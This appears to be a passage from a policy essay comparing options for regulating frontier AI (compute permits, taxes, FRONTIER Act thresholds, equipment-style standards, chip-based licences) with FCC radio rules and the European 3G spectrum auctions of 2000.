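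The multiplier is also the scheme's weak point. In the example, moving from 1.5 to 0.8 is worth $70 million to a company, so companies would put heavy pressure on evaluators. The weighting also loosens the cap. A thousand permits allow 10²⁷ operations if every multiplier is 1, but 25% more if every developer earns 0.8. A regulator could issue fewer permits as safeguards improved, but it would have to forecast the multipliers before each auction. Christoph concedes other difficulties, including that companies could split their work into pieces below the threshold and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance.

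This kind of permit allows a developer to train AI, and it resembles the 3G auctions more closely than any other AI proposal. The government fixes the supply and rival bids set the price. But a developer pays for each unit of computing instead of paying once for a twenty-year license. Christoph treats the revenue as secondary and would spend it on audits and testing in countries that lack them.

The computer scientists Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi have proposed cap-and-trade for inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Each company that deploys models would have a computing allowance. It would have to buy more if it exceeded the allowance, and could sell whatever it didn't use. Bornstein and Bedi want to reward efficient software, cut energy use and give academics and small companies a better chance against firms that compete on scale. Their scheme isn't aimed at dangerous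 models, and the owner of a dangerous but efficient model could make money by selling unused allowance.

A simpler option is a compute tax, under which the state charges for the computing power behind AI systems and data centres, and anyone may use as much as they will pay for. Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed* (2026) lists supporters' hopes that a tax would slow automation, help offset lost jobs and raise public money. Critics expect it to raise costs for businesses that use AI. Whoever runs the computers would probably be legally liable for the tax, but its design is not settled and supporters disagree about its purpose.

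These purposes conflict. A tax raises a lot of money only if companies keep doing most of their computing, but it slows automation only if they do less. Neither version distinguishes a model that could help make a weapon from one that translates recipes. Under a tax, a company with enough money can always train a bigger model, whereas a cap at least fixes the total amount of computing, whatever developers are willing to pay.

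### Why supporters expect a threshold to hold

Supporters of licences and permits doubt that AI work would move out of regulators' reach, because frontier training needs so much computing that few companies can do it and none can easily hide it. Christoph points out that computing is already "metered, logged and billed", and that cloud companies track use by the chip-hour. A regulator can therefore start from bills and electricity use before judging what a model can do. Some supporters would add controls built into the chips.

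A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time would need about 69 million hours, or nearly 8,000 years, to reach the July FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Reaching it in 90 days would take roughly 32,000 such chips and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $139 million. That is about 60 times the higher cost estimate for Falcon, Kapoor and Narayanan's example of a cheap model. A hobbyist or a typical startup would fall far below the threshold.

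Lawmakers have based their bills on this gap. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, described it as covering only "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. OpenAI's June plan, as Khan describes it, would cover about five companies, few enough for a regulator to plausibly keep track of.

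A threshold also leaves fewer developers with a reason to move, since a startup that trains a small model owes nothing. Foreign developers are not automatically exempt, because the July bill applies to companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". If publishing a model's weights calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, it counts as a substantial modification, and the developer must produce a new report. These rules do little against a foreign company that puts its weights online and ignores American law.

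The case for licensing or charging developers is strongest for the largest training runs. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, classes a developer as "large" only if it meets both a revenue test and a spending test. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on training and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report serious incidents to the government, but it would not need an annual audit or a published safety framework. The Secretary could still stop its work in an emergency, but only if someone told the Secretary about it. This gap in the oversight of undisclosed internal use comes from how the bill's sponsors defined the tiers, which they could change.

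Falling costs are harder to legislate for. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that any fixed capability soon becomes cheap, and if a model trained with 10²⁵ operations can one day do what worries regulators now, its developer will fall below the threshold. The July text requires the regulator to consider efficiency gains when it reviews the threshold, but allows it only to raise it. Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

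## The case for rules on equipment and effects in place of licences

Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, opposes AI licences but wants AI regulated. The FCC oversees more than three million spectrum licences and also sets limits for equipment that anyone may buy and use. In February 2024 Wheeler argued that AI policy should copy the equipment rules.

### Wheeler's charges against licences

In his Brookings essay, Wheeler argues that the licensing he supervised was anti-competitive, because only the companies the government had chosen could take part. He also says that it held back innovation, because those companies had few rivals, and that it enriched incumbents, who turned their economic power into political power and used that to protect their position.

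His main evidence comes from broadcasting. Broadcast licences originally came with duties to promote diverse voices, competition and fairness. At the industry's urging, the government weakened some of these duties and dropped others, but the stations kept their exclusive frequencies. The safety conditions on an AI licence could likewise be weakened over time while the barrier to newcomers remained.

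The objection that licences limit competition depends partly on scarcity. Two nearby stations can't share a frequency, so the FCC has to turn applicants away, whereas an AI regulator could license every developer that passed its tests. Newcomers would still bear the cost of applying, but the law would not limit how many could enter. The broadcasting example is more worrying, because any company has a reason to lobby against conditions it dislikes. Companies would have the same reason to lobby against Wheeler's preferred standards, although they would not have profits from an exclusive privilege to fund the lobbying.

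### Pirate radio and pirate AI

Wheeler also doubts that requiring a licence would stop people who don't have one. The FCC sends out vehicles with direction-finding equipment to look for pirate radio stations, which broadcast on licensed frequencies without permission. One station it closed while he was chairman consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in the attic of a Brooklyn tenement. Such stations lack the reach of licensed ones, but they can serve a neighbourhood and disrupt other people's reception.

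He expected "pirate AI" to follow the same pattern. Open models in early 2024 were smaller and less powerful than the leading closed ones, but they were free, easy to modify and good enough for many purposes. Wheeler quoted a leaked Google email whose author thought experimenting with models now took only "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop".

If anything, the comparison understates how hard enforcement would be. A pirate station can be traced by its signal, but a model running on a private laptop broadcasts nothing. Many of the people Wheeler had in mind, however, would not be pirates. Altman proposed requiring a licence only above a certain level of capability, so someone running a small open model would break no rule and would be closer to a Wi-Fi user. A pirate would be someone who ran a model powerful enough to need a licence without having one. That was unlikely in early 2024,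 before open models such as DeepSeek's came close to the leading ones.

### Standards for effects

Wheeler's favourite example of a better rule is the one that applied to Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy that giggled when touched. The toy gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet FCC limits on its effect on the spectrum, but the design was left to the manufacturer. Similarly, a building code can require a house to survive an earthquake without specifying how to drive a nail.

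Wheeler wants rules of this kind for everyone who offers AI, whatever their size. Some already exist, since fraud and discrimination are illegal with or without AI. For newer harms, he proposes a federal agency to bring companies, government and civil society together to write behavioural standards, and then to enforce them. He would still let the state set extra requirements for the most powerful models, such as testing by red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults). He called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea", because it included standards and an agency as well as the licence.

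Wheeler does not say what an AI standard would measure. An engineer can measure Elmo's signal with an instrument, but no comparable instrument measures a model's effect on society. He also gives priority to familiar harms, such as fake videos, over what he calls the hypothetical apocalypse. Supporters of licensing start from the catastrophic cases, where a penalty afterwards comes too late. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, shares Wheeler's doubts about licences but argues that policing harmful uses can easily become onerous and would not be enough for frontier AI.

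### How the United States regulates unlicensed radio

Part 15 of the FCC's rules governs Wi-Fi and most other unlicensed devices. The user must accept interference and switch off a device that causes it, but most of the detailed requirements apply to the manufacturer.

The best-known limit, in the Code of Federal Regulations, caps the output of a 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi transmitter at 1 watt. A manufacturer could get round a simple cap by fitting an antenna that concentrates the signal in one direction, so the rule takes the antenna into account. Every 3 decibels of this concentration, called gain, doubles the strength of the signal in the favoured direction. An ordinary router may use an antenna with up to 6 decibels of gain at full power. With a 9-decibel antenna, it has to cut its output to about half a watt.

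Other bands have stricter rules because they already had users. *Unlicensed National Information Infrastructure Devices*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a router to check for radar for 60 seconds before using certain 5 GHz channels. If radar appears later, the router must leave the channel within ten seconds and stay off it for at least half an hour. The manufacturer must ensure that the owner can't turn off radar detection.

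In much of the 6 GHz band, a router that transmits at the higher power level must send its coordinates, antenna height and serial number to an automated database, which returns the frequencies and maximum power it may use there. The router must check in every day. If it misses a day, it may keep transmitting until 11:59 p.m. the next day, and then it must stop until it reaches the database again. The company that runs the database may charge for the service. The spectrum is still legally unlicensed, although the router can't transmit for long without a current permission.

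According to a summary in The Regulatory Review, the law professor John Blevins credits the FCC with keeping its technical rules simple and correcting them over decades, and rejects the view that Wi-Fi was a happy accident. On his account, Wi-Fi is a success for regulation, so it offers weak support for having none.

### One router, from the laboratory to the shop

A company that wants to sell a new Wi-Fi router in the United States using the 2.4 GHz and 5 GHz bands must get it authorised before importing or advertising it. For some low-risk equipment, a supplier can arrange its own tests and vouch for the results. But a Wi-Fi router needs certification, which the FCC describes as its most rigorous procedure and reserves for devices with the greatest potential to cause harmful interference.

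The company first sends the router to an accredited laboratory that the FCC recognises. Engineers run it at its highest setting and add up the power from all its antennas. If four antennas put out 0.3 watts each, the total of 1.2 watts exceeds the 1-watt limit at 2.4 GHz, and the router fails. If the company turns each antenna down to 0.24 watts, the total falls to 0.96 watts and the router passes. The laboratory also measures how much signal leaks outside the permitted band and, if the router uses channels shared with radar, checks that it detects radar pulses.

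The FCC's *Approval Guide* sets out the remaining steps. The company registers with the FCC and applies to a telecommunication certification body, an outside organisation that reviews the test results and decides whether to approve the router. According to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), there are 39 such bodies, 23 of them in the United States. If it approves the router, the body issues a grant of certification and puts the supporting information in an FCC database, most of which the public can search. The company then labels the router, adds the required information to the manual and starts selling.

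Oversight continues after the sale. Certification bodies have to test samples of products they have approved, and a company that changes the design may need a new approval. Federal law bans the manufacture, import, sale and use of equipment that breaks the rules. The system relies heavily on honest testers. In the same order, the FCC tightened its supervision of them by requiring laboratories and certification bodies to disclose where their employees work.

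An owner may be able to change a router's behaviour through software after the laboratory has approved it, so the 5 and 6 GHz rules require manufacturers to stop anyone reprogramming a device to exceed its certified limits. In 2016, the router maker TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle an FCC investigation. Benton's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation* reports that some models could transmit above their approved power because users could change the country setting, which determined which country's rules the router followed.

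TP-Link's fix caused a different problem. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty* (2016) explains that the company blocked all outside software, including open-source programs that could make a router more secure. The FCC thought this went too far and had TP-Link agree to work with independent developers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, blamed the lockout on software security requirements the FCC had issued the year before. The FCC had wanted to control radio power, but for a while it also restricted what people could do with their own routers.

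### When equipment approval becomes a licence

A government that approves equipment can use that power for other purposes. On 23 March 2026 the FCC (2026) barred new models of foreign-made consumer routers from authorisation, after national security officials judged that the routers posed an unacceptable risk. Shops could still sell models the FCC had already approved, and households could keep their routers. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026) points out that nearly all consumer routers are made outside the United States, so the ban covered most new models.

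A manufacturer can avoid the ban by getting a conditional approval from the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security. A September notice from the FCC (2026) lists 21 companies with approvals for their routers, including Netgear, Nokia and SpaceX. Each approval names the company and its products and lasts at most about eighteen months. Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers* reports further approvals.

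These approvals look much like licences, because the government decides case by case which companies may bring new products to market, and for how long. The household that buys the router still needs no permission, so "unlicensed" remains accurate for the user, but it gives little information about the manufacturer's position. Rankin's phrase "permissionless innovation" describes the freedom to set up a network much better than it describes the freedom to sell a new router in 2026.

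### What the AI equivalent would regulate

The closest AI equivalent of equipment authorisation would be a test for each model before release. An accredited laboratory would check the model against published limits, a certification body would certify it, and inspectors would later test samples of what the company was selling.

Requiring a model to pass tests before release would be hard to distinguish from licensing, because the developer would need permission to release it, which is what Schiff's MONITOR Act would require. The main difference from a spectrum licence is that every model that met the standard would pass, so nobody would gain a right to exclude competitors. That answers most of Wheeler's objection to exclusive privileges, but it doesn't help a developer that can't afford the tests or can't wait for the results.

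Frequent changes to models would also make certification difficult. A router's radio stays much the same for years, whereas Ball notes that companies adjust their models almost weekly. The laboratories could never keep up if every adjustment needed a new certificate, but without new certificates the old ones would soon be out of date. Ball would therefore regulate the company and its safety practices instead of each model. In his scheme, the government authorises several private bodies to certify developers. Joining is voluntary, but developers have a reason to join because certification protects them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

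A rule could also bind the businesses that developers depend on. American radio law applies to importers and retailers as well as manufacturers, which makes it hard to get an unapproved router into shops. The nearest counterparts in AI are cloud companies, which rent out computing power, and websites that host model weights. A cloud company might have to identify any customer who books thousands of chips and report very large training runs. A hosting site might have to refuse weights that no laboratory had tested. These duties would not cover a developer with its own data centre, and people could still download untested weights from a foreign site or pass them to each other directly.

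### Licences built into chips

The third possibility is to put the control inside the chips that train and run AI. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how this might work in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which draws on a workshop of security, AI and policy researchers. They argue that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects that a handful of companies design and make. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them would not affect most computing.

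A chip licence in this sense is a digital key that unlocks a set amount of computing. A meter in the chip counts the work done. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner gets another key. The issuer signs each key with a secret code, and the chip checks the signature so the owner can't forge a key. Each key also names a particular chip and carries a serial number, which prevents the owner from using it twice or on another chip.

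A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time would use up a key that allows 10²¹ operations in about 29 days. A 90-day training run would need three renewals, and the regulator could halt the run by refusing any of them. The 6 GHz router that has to contact a database every day works on a similar principle.

Chips could also help prove their location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Internet connections are slower than light and their speeds vary a good deal, so a closer estimate requires assumptions about the route. An owner who rented a fast private line could make a distant chip seem nearer than it was.

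Much of the technology exists in some form. Many modern AI chips already track the quantities that a meter would use, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licensing AI chips as being at an early stage. A chip's owner also has physical access to it, and can try to tamper with the meter or extract its secret codes. Another problem is that a meter counts operations regardless of their purpose. Whoever issued the keys could stop a hospital's research as easily as a weapons project, so chip licensing would give the state more control than the licences Wheeler objected to.

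### Radio power and model weights

Equipment rules work for Wi-Fi largely because a radio's power is physical and easy to measure. Two competent laboratories should get nearly the same reading from the same router. AI testers have no agreed unit of danger, and they may miss a harmful ability because they asked the wrong questions.

Open-weight models raise a further problem because, as Ball points out, anyone with access to a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing. A certificate for the original model would then not apply to the version in use. TP-Link could lock the radio settings and still let owners install other software, but a model's safeguards and abilities are stored in the same weights, so a developer has no obvious way to lock one and leave the other open. A faulty router interferes only with nearby equipment, whereas copies of a model can spread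 around the world within hours, and nobody can recall them. In 2025 Ball thought that the benefits of open frontier models probably still outweighed the added risks, but that this could change as models became more capable.

Supporters of hardware controls reply that weights are of limited use without machines to run them. Suppose one chip can hold 20 conversations at once. Someone with a single chip and a stolen model can run a small private service, but a million simultaneous conversations would take 50,000 chips, plus buildings and electricity. A regulator could find an operation of that size. The same applies to a fraud ring running thousands of AI agents, or to a company training a successor to the model it downloaded.

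This reply is persuasive for harms that grow with the amount of use. It is much weaker where one good answer is enough to cause harm, such as instructions for making a weapon or details of a flaw in a widely used program, because someone with only a few chips could wait a week for that answer.

Rising efficiency also weakens the reply over time. Ball expects any costly AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, if the whole saving came from needing fewer chips, a task that takes 1,000 chips today would take 100 after one year and a single chip after three years. To keep up, regulators would have to extend the controls to ever smaller computers. That would make it increasingly hard to concentrate on the largest developers and leave startups and academic researchers alone, as O'Gara and colleagues want to do.

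## What operators paid for 3G licences and why prices differed

European governments auctioned 3G licences at very different prices. In 2000, Britain's licences sold for about 650 euros per inhabitant and Switzerland's for 20, although the frequencies and technology were much the same.

### How Britain reached £22.5 billion

When planning began in 1997, Britain had four mobile operators (Vodafone, BT Cellnet, Orange and One2One) and expected to sell four 3G licences. The economists advising the government worried that outsiders might not bid, because they could expect to lose to incumbents that already had masts, customers and known brands. In *The Biggest Auction Ever*, Binmore and Klemperer (2001) describe the auction their team designed in response. The price would rise until five bidders were left, and each would then make a single sealed offer for one of the four licences. A weaker company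 would have some chance at that stage, because a stronger one would not know how much it had to bid to win.

The government never used this design. Engineers later advised that the spectrum had room for five licences, and officials reserved one of the two largest, licence A, for a company new to the British market. No company could win more than one licence, so at least one outsider was certain to win one. Officials also secured the right for the newcomer's customers to use an incumbent's older network while the newcomer built its own. The investment bank Rothschild promoted the auction for a fee that rose with the number of bidders. Nine outsiders entered against the four incumbents.

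Bidding opened on 6 March 2000 at little more than the reserve prices, the lowest the government would accept, which came to £500 million for all five licences. The government's advisers expected between £1 billion and £3 billion in total. Some of the early bids were not very serious. In round 76 One2One offered £1,212,100,000, which was as close to a string of ones and twos as the rules allowed. Around round 94, the cheapest licence passed £2 billion and five of the outsiders left almost together. Several of them had arranged funding up to about that amount. Three more left over the next fifty rounds, and the auction ended on 27 April after round 150. The National Audit Office recorded these results:

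| Licence | Winner | Spectrum in each direction | Price | Price per MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (newcomers only) | TIW | 15 MHz | £4.385 billion | £292 million |
| B | Vodafone | 15 MHz | £5.964 billion | £398 million |
| C | BT | 10 MHz | £4.030 billion | £403 million |
| D | One2One | 10 MHz | £4.004 billion | £400 million |
| E | Orange | 10 MHz | £4.095 billion | £409 million |

Licence A sold for £1.6 billion less than licence B, though it was at least as large, because the rules barred incumbents from bidding on it. The National Audit Office concluded from the bidding that BT would have valued licence A more highly than did TIW, the North American company that won it. Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong conglomerate, took over the licence soon afterwards and used it to launch the Three network.

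### What the incumbents stood to lose

An incumbent bid for a 3G licence to protect its existing business as well as to profit from new services. Suppose its existing business is worth £10 billion. With a licence, new services would raise the company's value to £12 billion. Without one, customers would leave for rivals with better phones and its value would fall to £5 billion. The company can rationally pay up to £7 billion for the licence, of which £2 billion is for the new services and £5 billion is to avoid losing existing business.

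In an article for the London School of Economics, Myers suggests that some incumbents came to see a licence as essential to their survival and may have been willing to bid even more, up to the value of the entire business, or £12 billion in this example. The stock market added to the pressure, because telecoms shares were at an all-time peak and an operator that failed to win a licence could expect its share price to fall.

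Binmore and Klemperer reject the complaint that the auction forced incumbents to overpay. They point out that outsiders, who had no British mobile business to protect, set the price. NTL, the last outsider to drop out, was a cable company whose network covered a third of British households and which already supplied transmitters to the mobile operators. When TIW outbid it for licence A, NTL switched to the smaller licences and bid their prices up to about £4 billion each.

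That is a good answer to the claim that fear alone produced the price, but fear still mattered. An ascending auction stops when the last loser gives up, so an incumbent's fear determines how high it will bid if a rival keeps bidding. Had every losing outsider left at £2 billion, the same anxious incumbents would have paid roughly half the £4 billion price. Had the incumbents been calmer, one of them might have dropped out before NTL did, ending the auction at a lower price.

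Rivalry between incumbents probably explains much of the extra price of licence B. BT bid against Vodafone for it until the price was about 50% above that of a small licence, then settled for licence C. BT said afterwards that it had deliberately made Vodafone pay more. Klemperer (2002) finds this plausible in *Some Observations on the British and German 3G Telecom Auctions*. Some analysts valued a large licence at 1.5 times a small one because it had 1.5 times the spectrum, and BT may have guessed that Vodafone did the same. If so, BT could push the price to that level with little risk of winning. Vodafone would then have less money for later auctions, and investors could not say that Vodafone had got a better deal than BT.

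Timing also helped the Treasury. Two incumbents, One2One and Orange, went to court over the rule about sharing older networks, and the delay pushed the auction to the peak of the stock market boom. The National Audit Office thought this probably added billions of pounds to the proceeds. Britain was also the first country to auction 3G spectrum, and bidders believed an early win would strengthen their position with equipment makers and in later contests.

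Sir Peter Bonfield, BT's chief executive, later said that the industry had "spent £10 billion too much", but few investors seem to have thought so in the summer of 2000. In July, Hutchison sold 35% of its new British business to the Dutch operator KPN and Japan's NTT DoCoMo at a price that valued the licence at about £6 billion, well above what Hutchison had paid in April.

### Six auctions in one year

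Five more European countries auctioned 3G licences before the end of 2000. The revenue figures below come from *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001), the bidder counts from the National Audit Office, and most of the incumbent counts from *The Dutch UMTS-Auction* (van Damme, 2002).

| Country | Auction ended | Incumbents | Licences sold | Bidders | Revenue per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
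| Britain | April | 4 | 5 | 13 | €650 |
| Netherlands | July | 5 | 5 | 6 | €170 |
| Germany | August | 4 | 6 | 7 | €615 |
| Italy | October | 4 | 5 | 6 | €240 |
| Austria | November | 4 | 6 | 6 | €100 |
| Switzerland | December | 3 | 4 | 4 | €20 |

The countries were selling nearly identical licences. Most analysts assumed that a licence was worth roughly the same amount per inhabitant across Western Europe, and a little more in rich countries and in central ones, where an operator could share costs with networks in neighbouring countries. Switzerland is both rich and central, so its licences should have been among the most expensive per inhabitant.

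Klemperer attributes the price differences to how well each auction attracted outsiders and prevented bidders from cooperating. An ascending auction is risky on both counts when few companies are interested. A strong company can always top a weaker one's bid, so the weaker one may not enter. Bidders can also use the early rounds to signal how they want to divide the licences, and punish anyone who does not go along. Sealed bids reduce both problems, though they may give a licence to a company that values it less than a rival does.

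Klemperer was the principal auction theorist advising the British government, so he is comparing other countries' work with his own. He also judges success mainly by revenue. Van Damme objects to this in the Dutch case because raising money was never an official aim of that auction. Members of parliament had preferred low prices because they feared operators would pass the cost on to customers. Van Damme's objection concerns whether the Dutch auction failed, so Klemperer's account of why the price was low could still be correct.

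### Too few outsiders in the Netherlands, Italy and Switzerland

The Dutch adopted the British rules for five licences, but they already had five operators. An outsider could win only by displacing one of them, and a licence was worth far less to an outsider than to an incumbent. Van Damme estimated that a 3G customer would pay 40 euros a month, starting two years after the auction. At a discount rate of 1% a month, that income was worth about 3,000 euros at the time of the auction. In a market of six million customers, an incumbent with a one-third share would collect 6 billion euros and spend 1 billion on its network, so the licence would be worth 5 billion. A newcomer with a 10% share would collect 1.8 billion and spend a third more on its network, so the licence would be worth about half a billion. The gap would be wider still if the estimate counted the existing business that an incumbent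 would lose without a licence.

Strong foreign companies could see this too. Deutsche Telekom, Hutchison and NTT DoCoMo joined forces with Dutch incumbents instead of bidding against them, and the competition authorities let them. The only newcomer to bid on its own was Versatel, a weak company. The government believed that it could not legally impose a firm minimum price, so nearly all the bidders did not bid in the opening rounds and the asking prices fell towards zero. After prices recovered, the incumbent Telfort wrote to Versatel threatening to sue for damages if it kept bidding, claiming that Versatel could only be trying to raise its rivals' costs. The government did nothing when Versatel complained, and Versatel then stopped bidding. The auction raised less than 3 billion euros, compared with the government's forecast of almost 10 billion.

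Italy tried to avoid the same result. It had four incumbents and offered five licences, and its rules let the government withdraw a licence if there were not more serious bidders than licences. Six companies qualified, but by October it was clear from the earlier auctions who the strongest bidders were. Telefónica and Sonera, which had both lost in Britain, bid together, and other companies gave up before the start. Blu, a joint venture between BT and several Italian firms, quit in less than two days at a price just above the reserve, leaving five bidders for five licences. Officials suspected that Blu had entered only to keep the fifth licence on sale, but an investigation found no evidence of this. Italy had hoped to raise more than 25 billion euros and raised just under 14 billion.

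Switzerland had nine potential bidders for four licences a week before its auction was due. Some dropped out and others merged their bids, which the rules allowed, until four were left. The government postponed the sale for a month and tried to change the rules, but the remaining bidders successfully argued that it was legally bound by the original ones. The auction took three hours. According to Swissinfo's *Bidders fork out "paltry" sums for Swiss UMTS licences* (2000), three companies paid the minimum of 50 million francs and Orange paid 55 million, 205 million in total. Lengwiler (2001) noted in the *Swiss Journal of Economics and Statistics* that the public had expected "several billion".

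The Swiss companies paid less than they thought 3G was worth. Klemperer cites a study by Roland Meeks, which found that shares in Swisscom, one of the winners, jumped when the field shrank from five bidders to four. After allowing for movements in the wider market, Meeks calculated that investors now expected the bidders to pay about 570 euros per head less than before. The estimate has a margin of 320 euros either way, but even the low end, 250 euros, is more than twelve times what the bidders paid.

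### An expensive misjudgement in Germany

Germany let the bidders decide how many licences there would be. It auctioned twelve blocks of spectrum, and each winner had to take two or three, so there could be four to six 3G networks. Seven companies took part. When Debitel dropped out, the price was about 55% of the British level per head, and the remaining six could have ended the auction by taking two blocks each.

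The two market leaders, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone's subsidiary Mannesmann, kept bidding for three blocks each to drive out a sixth company, which would have left them with more spectrum and one fewer competitor. Such a gamble can make sense even when it is unlikely to succeed. If a leader raises the price by €10 million a block and nobody leaves, it pays €20 million more for the two blocks it would have won anyway. If driving out the sixth company would be worth €2 billion to the leader after it pays for the third block, the raise is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is better than 1%.

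But the leaders kept pushing when success was unlikely and stopped as it was becoming likely. The weakest companies still in the auction had bid in Britain, directly or through an affiliate, and had stayed in there until prices were near their final level. Deutsche Telekom cut its demand to two blocks just as the German price approached that British level, and Mannesmann followed. All six companies ended up with two blocks each. They could have had the same division at the start for about 250 euros per head less.

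Economists still disagreed about this two years later. *The Third Generation (UMTS) Spectrum Auction in Germany* (Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter, 2001) offered a model in which the leaders' behaviour was rational. Klemperer replied that the model worked only if the leaders thought the weaker companies were more likely to leave at low prices than at high ones, which was hard to believe after the British auction. He suspected that each leader feared cutting back first, in case the other then won three blocks cheaply and looked better managed. Some observers also wondered whether Deutsche Telekom was less careful with its money because the German government owned most of the company.

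Austria used the German rules three months later and had only six bidders for the twelve blocks. The week before the auction, Telekom Austria said publicly that it would be satisfied with two blocks but would bid for a third if a rival did. The bidding stopped soon after it began, at 100 euros per head, just above the reserve price of 90. Wolfstetter (2001) argued in *The Swiss UMTS Spectrum Auction Flop* that Switzerland should have borrowed from the German and Austrian design instead of the British one. Klemperer saw little difference between the Austrian and Swiss results, except that Austria had set a less absurd reserve price, since neither auction drew more bidders than there were winners.

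### How much the market's mood explains

Investors lost much of their enthusiasm for 3G during 2000. The Dow Jones index of European telecoms shares fell by more than a third between the British and Swiss auctions. Just after the British sale, some analysts predicted that the Swiss auction would raise 1,000 euros per head, but by the week before it was planned to take place they had cut their forecast to 400 to 600 euros.

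Licence values can change by a larger percentage than revenue forecasts because a licence is worth only the revenue left after the cost of building the network. If an operator expects revenue of €10 billion and costs of €8 billion, it can pay up to €2 billion for the licence. If its revenue forecast falls by 10% and its costs stay the same, it can pay only €1 billion.

The falling market cannot explain most of the differences. Germany's auction came after the Dutch one and raised more than three times as much per head. In 2001, after valuations had collapsed, Belgium and Greece sold licences to their incumbents at the reserve price and still raised about 45 euros per head each, more than double the Swiss figure. Denmark raised 95 euros per head that September. It had four incumbents and four licences, the combination most likely to deter outsiders, but it used sealed bids and kept the number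 of bidders secret. A newcomer outbid one of the incumbents for a licence.

*Using and Abusing Economic Theory* (Klemperer, 2002) estimates that bidders valued the licences at 300 to 700 euros per head in all six auctions of 2000. Much of the evidence for this estimate comes from analysts and share prices during a bubble, so it may well be too high. Even if a change in market sentiment had cut the value of a licence to a half or a quarter between April and December, that would fall far short of explaining a thirtyfold difference in price.

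### Using the price differences as a test

Many of the differences in price came from the number of bidders and the reserve price, which had little to do with demand for mobile data. This helps researchers test whether high fees slow down networks or raise customers' bills. If they do, the effect should be easier to see in Britain and Germany, where operators paid more, than in Switzerland or Austria. The test would be much weaker if every country had charged what its licences were worth, because high fees would then have gone with promising markets. Countries that held beauty contests widen the range of fees further. Telefónica paid almost nothing for its licence in Spain, which held a beauty contest, while its consortium spent more than $7 billion on a licence in Germany.

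A weakness of the test is that several companies operated both in countries where licences were cheap and in countries where they were expensive. The National Audit Office's advisers expected these companies to spread their licence costs across all their markets. If a group that had borrowed heavily to pay for a British licence then cut its spending everywhere, its Swiss network would suffer too, and a comparison between the two countries would not show the damage.

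An auction price is also a poor measure of what a service is worth. Part of the British price reflected what incumbents would lose if they were shut out, a risk they faced because the government was selling a fixed number of places in the industry. An auction of AI licences could produce the same kind of price only if the government limited the number of licences and developers needed one to stay in business.

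## Whether licence fees caused the debt and the late networks

Economists who favour auctions argue that a licence fee cannot delay a network because, once paid, it is a sunk cost that no later decision can recover. Binmore and Klemperer imagine the government refunding the 3G fees, with interest, in 2010. Operators would already be charging the most profitable prices, so they would have no reason to charge less, and their shareholders would keep the refund. Likewise, a builder who inherited a plot asks as much for a new house as one who paid full price for the land.

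Investment should follow the same logic. Suppose an operator has paid €8 billion for a licence, and a network that costs €5 billion to build will bring in €7 billion. The operator loses €6 billion in total if it builds the network and €8 billion if it stops now, so it builds. It would also have built if the licence had been free. *From 2G to 3G*, a study of how mobile standards developed, quotes *The Economist* as expecting indebted winners to have "the strongest possible incentive" to launch new services. Two of the British winners said that the high price had encouraged them to move faster. If they were right, the sunk-cost argument is incomplete, because past payments can affect managers' decisions and could presumably also lead them to delay.

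The argument applies only to fees that do not grow with use. Binmore and Klemperer describe American auctions of oil tracts in which companies bid a share of their revenue. A winner that had promised 80% would develop a field only if its revenue would exceed five times the cost of production, and most fields stayed undeveloped. Kwon, Lee and Oh (2010) argue in *Economic and policy implications of spectrum license fee payment methods* that how a government collects a fee matters more than whether it holds an auction.

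### How a past fee could still cause delay

The €5 billion network gets built only if the operator has the money or can borrow it. Suppose it borrowed the €8 billion for the licence and now needs another €5 billion. If the network brings in €7 billion and all the lenders have an equal claim on it, the new lenders would recover five thirteenths of that, or about €2.7 billion. They therefore refuse to lend, and the network isn't built even though it would bring in more than it cost to build. *License Allocation and Performance in Telecommunications Markets* (2005) sets out a similar model, in which firms borrow for both the licence and the network. Because the firms may default, they invest less the more they owe for the licence.

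Bauer (2002), in *The Impact of Entry Costs on the Subsequent Evolution of the Market*, describes a milder version, in which lenders charge more instead of refusing to lend. Higher interest rates also make waiting more attractive. Postponing €5 billion of spending for a year saves €300 million in interest at 6% and €500 million at 10%, so an operator with a poor credit rating gains more by waiting until the handsets are ready. In *3rd generation (3G) mobile telecommunication services*, a doctoral thesis on the European licences, Mackley (2009) uses the theory of financial options to show that a high fee can delay investment.

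Binmore and Klemperer accepted that, in theory, scarce credit could slow investment. But they doubted that many highly profitable projects would go unfunded, and pointed out that at least four of the five British winners had arranged the money for their networks by summer 2001. Some of it came from equipment makers. According to the South China Morning Post's *Funding famine kicking in for would-be 3G operators*, Nokia lent £460 million to Hutchison's British venture and €2 billion to Orange. Operators could evidently still borrow, although their need for loans from a supplier suggests that banks were reluctant to lend.

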